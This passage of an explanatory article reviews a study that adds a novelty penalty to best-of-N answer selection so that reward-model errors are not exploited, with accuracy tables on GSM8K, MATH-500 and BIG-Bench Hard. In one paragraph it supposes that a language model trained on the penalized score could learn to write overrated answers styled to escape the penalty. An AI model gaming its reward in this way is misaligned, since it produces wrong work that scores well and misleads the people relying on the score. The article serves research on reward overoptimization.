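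They tested this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, and up to 512 answers per question. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics, and BIG-Bench Hard contains reasoning tasks from outside mathematics. In the table, the first figure is the accuracy at the best N and the second is the accuracy at N = 512, both in percent.

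| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

On GSM8K, sampling more answers eventually lowered the reward model's accuracy by almost eight points, and the penalty prevented most of that loss. Yu and colleagues say that accuracy rises steadily with the number of samples, N, once they add the penalty, but their figures show a drop of 1.5 points from the peak. Some drop is expected because the peak is the best result among several values of N. The rest could come from wrong answers that the reward model scores too highly and the predictor penalizes too little.

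The last row shows selection by the penalty alone, which returns the most predictable answer regardless of reward. This was almost as good as the combination on GSM8K and better on the other two sets. Much of the improvement may therefore come from a preference for typical answers, which works when a model's typical answer is better than the one its reward model scores highest.

One of their examples is consistent with this. Sarah washes 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and Raymond washes half as much as Sarah. The question is how much Raymond's and David's loads differ. Of 1,000 answers, the reward model scored highest a long one that halved David's 100 pounds instead of Sarah's 400. The penalty moved it down to 996th place. Yu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the answer not ending in the required format. The predictor may have responded to the missing format and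 not to the faulty arithmetic.

Best-of-N is also a fairly weak search. It draws 512 answers from an unchanged language model and cannot adjust them to lower the penalty, whereas an offline robot policy can adjust its actions. Training the language model on the penalized score would be a harder test, because the model could learn to write overrated answers in a style that receives a low novelty penalty.

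### Why the choice of target matters

Yu and colleagues also tried ordinary RND, with a random network as the target. They combined the reward and the penalty with different weights, where 0 means the reward alone and 1 means the penalty alone. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512.

| Weight of the penalty | Reward-model features as target | Random target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.2 | 71.2 |
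| 0.4 | 76.0 | 72.1 |
| 0.6 | 80.2 | 73.1 |
| 0.8 | 81.0 | 74.9 |
| 1 | 79.8 | 72.9 |

At a weight of 0.8, accuracy was 74.9% with the random target and 81.0% with the reward model's features. The random target recovered less than four of the percentage points that the reward model had lost by N = 512, and it slightly lowered the best accuracy over all values of N.

Yu and colleagues conclude that a useful penalty needs task-relevant features. The reward depends on the reward model's hidden states, so an answer that earns its reward in an unusual way is likely to produce unusual hidden states. A random network has no such connection to the reward, so it may respond strongly to wording that doesn't affect the reward and weakly to whatever caused the reward model's error.

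Their mathematical analysis supports using a penalty but doesn't explain this gap. It treats each answer as a random vector of features. The true reward depends on a few directions, and the learned reward adds a spurious part that depends on the other directions. If the spurious part varies as much as the true one, choosing by the learned reward earns about 29% (1 − 1/√2) less true reward than the best choice would. With a suitable penalty, the loss stays below a fixed limit however large N becomes, while the best attainable reward keeps growing.

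The proof uses random targets, which did poorly in the experiment. They work in the proof because it assumes the vectors are already the reward model's features, so even a random function of them depends on relevant features. The proof also assumes that the predictor's training data don't vary in the spurious directions, but in the experiment the predictor trained on ordinary samples from the same language model, which would include some odd answers. The mathematical model also doesn't reproduce the fall in accuracy on GSM8K, because in it the true reward of the chosen answer rises with N even without a penalty, though more slowly.

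Predictor size mattered here, as it did for robots. Yu and colleagues compared four small predictors with two that had the full architecture. The full predictors imitated the reward model's features with about half the error (0.127, compared with 0.242 to 0.281 for the small ones). Yet accuracy at N = 512 was lower with the full predictors, at 78.4% and 80.2%, than with the small ones, at 81.3% to 82.2%. Yu and colleagues' explanation is that the full predictors also reconstructed the features of unfamiliar answers, which is the overgeneralization that Nikulin and colleagues had noticed with oversized predictors.
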